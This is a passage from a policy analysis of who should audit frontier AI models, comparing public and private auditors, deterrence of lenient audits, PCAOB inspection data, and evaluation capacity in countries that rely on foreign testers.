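Eight of the nine cases come from the United States: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's auditing of large online platforms. Stein and colleagues scored each industry on what they call criticality, which is high if risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, companies' claims are expensive to verify, and the audit involves sensitive information.

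Public bodies did more of the auditing in critical industries and in those dominated by a few firms. For nuclear cybersecurity, government staff help write the tests, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

From this pattern Stein and colleagues derive three steps for deciding who should do an audit:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it.
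2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits both answers.

For AI, they would involve public bodies directly in tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and need "grey-box" or "white-box" access, meaning a partial or full view of a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a company's management and most of its security, and run standard question sets that need only the model's answers. In Heron's case, government scientists would look inside the model for hidden knowledge of viruses, and a private firm would check who could copy its weights.

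Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes what governments do rather than what works. It also relies on rough measures, such as using the number of Google News results to gauge public interest in a risk. A government can also look heavily involved while leaving most of the checking to companies, as the FAA did.

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many auditing staff a government would need. They counted the public employees who work on audits in seven of the industries and scaled the numbers to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, the size of US generative AI in 2024.

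| Industry | Public staff | Scaled to $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a government that audits advanced AI directly may need hundreds of people, but the estimate is very rough. The nuclear figure is so high because they divided a few dozen staff by the small market for nuclear cybersecurity, about $540 million, rather than by the nuclear industry's revenue. The figure for company accounts is too low because it counts two employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and leaves out the separate board that inspects auditors. Canadian Accountant, citing the Financial Times,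 reports that the board had about 500 people examining audits in December 2025. Scaled the same way, those 500 would come to about 86.

A second estimate, built from individual tasks, is more useful for a government that wants to check audits without doing them all. Stein and colleagues expected that, if AI risks proved critical, each of the four most demanding kinds of model test would take 10 to 100 people a month, while judging the evidence from all of a model's tests would take 3 to 20 people a month. Judging evidence therefore takes far fewer people than producing it, though a reviewer may not notice an attack that the testers never tried.

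### The case for private auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would give private auditors much of the work that Stein and colleagues reserve for public bodies. These auditors would examine models' internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues do not want to depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and moving fast enough.

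They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

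The government would approve the standards of a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Company boards and executives would receive the full audit reports, but regulators only "in some cases". A government that wanted to re-check an audit would need a firmer right to the full report.

Both papers support using private firms to audit management and security, and having someone review the auditors. Robert Trager of Oxford contributed to both, although contributors to the second did not have to endorse all of it. The papers disagree mainly about the most sensitive tests. Stein and colleagues see sensitive information as a reason for a public body to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would protect it through access rules, for example by letting only part of the audit team read certain documents on the company's premises. Auditors would still need government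 clearance for tests that use classified data.

Stein and colleagues want public institutes to carry out audits partly so that their staff learn how to do them, whereas Brundage and colleagues want to expand the supply of private auditors quickly. Many contributors to the Brundage paper work for organisations that evaluate AI or might audit it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may be more confident in private auditors than an outsider would be. But a country without skilled testers cannot wait years to train them, and private auditors may be the only ones available.

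A government that relies on private auditors still needs expertise of its own. The body that audits the auditors has to recognise a bad audit, and the government has to know enough to approve that body's standards.

### When honesty pays

A simple rule from the economics of deterrence shows how much this expertise is worth. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest if

*r × d × L > G*

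Here *r* is the chance that the government re-checks an audit, *d* is the chance that a re-check exposes a false pass, *L* is what the auditor then loses, and *G* is what it gains from being lenient.

Suppose passing Heron without proper tests is worth $2 million to an auditor in saved work and repeat business, and the government re-checks one audit in ten. If the government detects half of the false passes it re-checks, the auditor has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, so its loss from being caught has to exceed $40 million to deter it. If the government detects only a tenth, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the loss has to exceed $200 million.

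A government with weak testers would have to re-check half of all audits, instead of one in ten, to get back to a 5 per cent chance, so hiring skilled testers may well be cheaper.

The rule leaves out several practical constraints. An auditor cannot lose more than it has, and $200 million is almost three times METR's recent funding commitments. Officials may also be reluctant to punish an auditor they cannot replace.

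If officials punish every difference between two red teams' results, they may also punish honest auditors, who may then leave the field or fail every model to protect themselves. The rule assumes that an auditor knows it is giving a false pass. An auditor that sincerely trusts a poor method will not change it because of a threat of punishment, so the government needs someone who can explain what is wrong with it.

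Even without re-checks, an employee may report a bad auditor, or an accident may reveal what the auditor missed. Many auditors also care about doing good work and would be honest without any threat of exposure.

The rule, combined with the estimate of 10 to 100 people for a month, gives a rough idea of the staff needed. A government that oversees five companies, each assessed twice a year, needs the equivalent of 8 to 83 full-time staff to repeat one demanding test from every assessment. Repeating a test from only one assessment in ten would take 1 to 8. But nobody knows in advance whether that test will concern viruses, hacking or deception, so the government needs specialists in all three. A few dozen people therefore seems a sensible minimum even for occasional re-checks. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff.

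### How the United States inspects its financial auditors

Brundage and colleagues base their idea of an auditor of auditors on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron and other companies collapsed, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. It is a non-profit corporation that sets standards, inspects audits and punishes auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its board and approves its budget. The audited companies still choose and pay their auditors.

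The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick audits mainly by risk and choose some at random. They then examine whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If it did not, they record what the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency.

The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The figures come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

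| Year of inspection | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |

These figures probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. A deficiency also does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. Even so, inspectors found that auditors in a mature profession, with detailed standards and regular inspections, often signed opinions without enough evidence. New AI auditors are unlikely to do better if no one checks them.

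PCAOB inspectors can find missing work in an auditor's files without repeating the whole audit, and this part of their method would suit AI. An inspector of AI audits could read the logs of Heron's assessment and see that the red team had skipped half its planned attacks, which takes less skill than finding a weakness the team missed.

Inspections may lead auditors to concentrate on keeping tidy files. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, argues in Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator* that inspections reward auditors for proving they followed procedures, not for finding serious problems in a company's accounts. An auditor of AI systems could similarly keep perfect records of 1,000 test attacks, even if no competent hacker would try any of them.

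### The PCAOB in 2026

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the Big Four's combined deficiency rate dropped to 8 per cent in the 2025 inspections. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in one year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved but had rates of 34 and 33 per cent.

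George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that better auditing explains all of this. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that chance alone produced the latest fall at 1 in 14,000.

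Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to challenge it before the board, and they can later appeal to the SEC. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members. The dates on the four firms' final reports also spanned nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four reports had the same date.

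Kramer calls his explanation speculative. The firms' rates were already falling before the new board arrived, and real improvement could account for much of the change. But the law keeps the drafts and appeals confidential, so the public cannot tell how much. A future AI overseer could avoid this doubt by publishing how many findings it dropped after a challenge, without naming the companies.

The PCAOB also expected to cut its staff from 864 to 817 during 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from May that the PCAOB was considering deep cuts to the unit that oversees accounting firms.

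The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' own systems for controlling quality. At the same time, the PCAOB has relaxed its standard for those systems. In June it proposed that the largest firms no longer need an outside expert to evaluate these systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It voted to ease the standard in September (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*), and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*).

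Reviewing a firm's system can reveal a fault that affects hundreds of audits. But if inspectors open fewer files, they are less likely to catch an auditor who goes easy on one valuable client. PCAOB fines also fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million across 37 disciplinary actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). That averages less than $500,000 per action, so most of an auditor's potential loss has to come from lost clients or a ban.

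An AI overseer modeled on the PCAOB could therefore start with skilled inspectors and strong penalties but lose both after an election. Its funding would protect it only partly. Public companies and securities brokers cover the PCAOB's costs through a fee, but the SEC still decides how much the PCAOB can spend.

### Governments that rely on foreign evaluators

Most governments have neither a leading AI company to regulate nor an institute like AISI, and they depend on tests carried out by other countries or the companies themselves. Some take part in joint exercises run by an international network of public AI institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who did what in the network's three published exercises and in twelve African evaluation projects.

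They separate authority over a test's design from authority over what the test runs on, such as computing power and access to models. In the network's exercises, the institutes in charge had both. They set the framework, ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results.

Kenya, the only African member, gained more say over test design from one exercise to the next. In the first, its staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the second, on AI agents, they wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the published records do not show Kenya running a model in either exercise, and the lead institutes' tools scored the tasks it had written. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

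Kenya could therefore steer part of the testing, but nothing in the records shows that it could verify the results. Verification matters because automated scoring of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring tools.

Money does not fully explain the division of work. According to the records, Canada did not run a model in any of the exercises either, though it is a rich country. It may have preferred its role. Independent tests also do not always need expensive equipment. In Uganda, Sunbird AI designed and ran its own evaluation of speech recognition on about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time. Adan and colleagues found that African teams were highly independent only in this project and one other, where they controlled both the design and the resources. The researchers count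 the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so the link between controlling resources and being independent is partly a matter of definition.

Even a government that can run tests may have no power to act on the results. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings, and only the EU legally required evaluations from model developers.

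These governments also have little power to punish a foreign evaluator. If a British laboratory wrongly reports that Heron is safe in Kiswahili, Kenya has no contract to cancel and no licence to revoke. The laboratory would lose almost nothing apart from its reputation, so under the rule for honest auditing, even frequent and skilful re-checks would not deter it much.

Kenya could still use re-checks to find out whether to trust the report, and it would not need an institute the size of AISI to do them. Suppose a small team of Kiswahili speakers buys ordinary access to Heron, repeats 200 of the laboratory's conversations and scores the answers by hand. If the team finds that the automated scorer missed 30 dangerous answers, the government can publish them and stop its ministries from buying Heron until the developer fixes the problem. Adan and colleagues would go further by giving every participant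 in a joint exercise direct access to the models and having each one lead at least one part of the testing.
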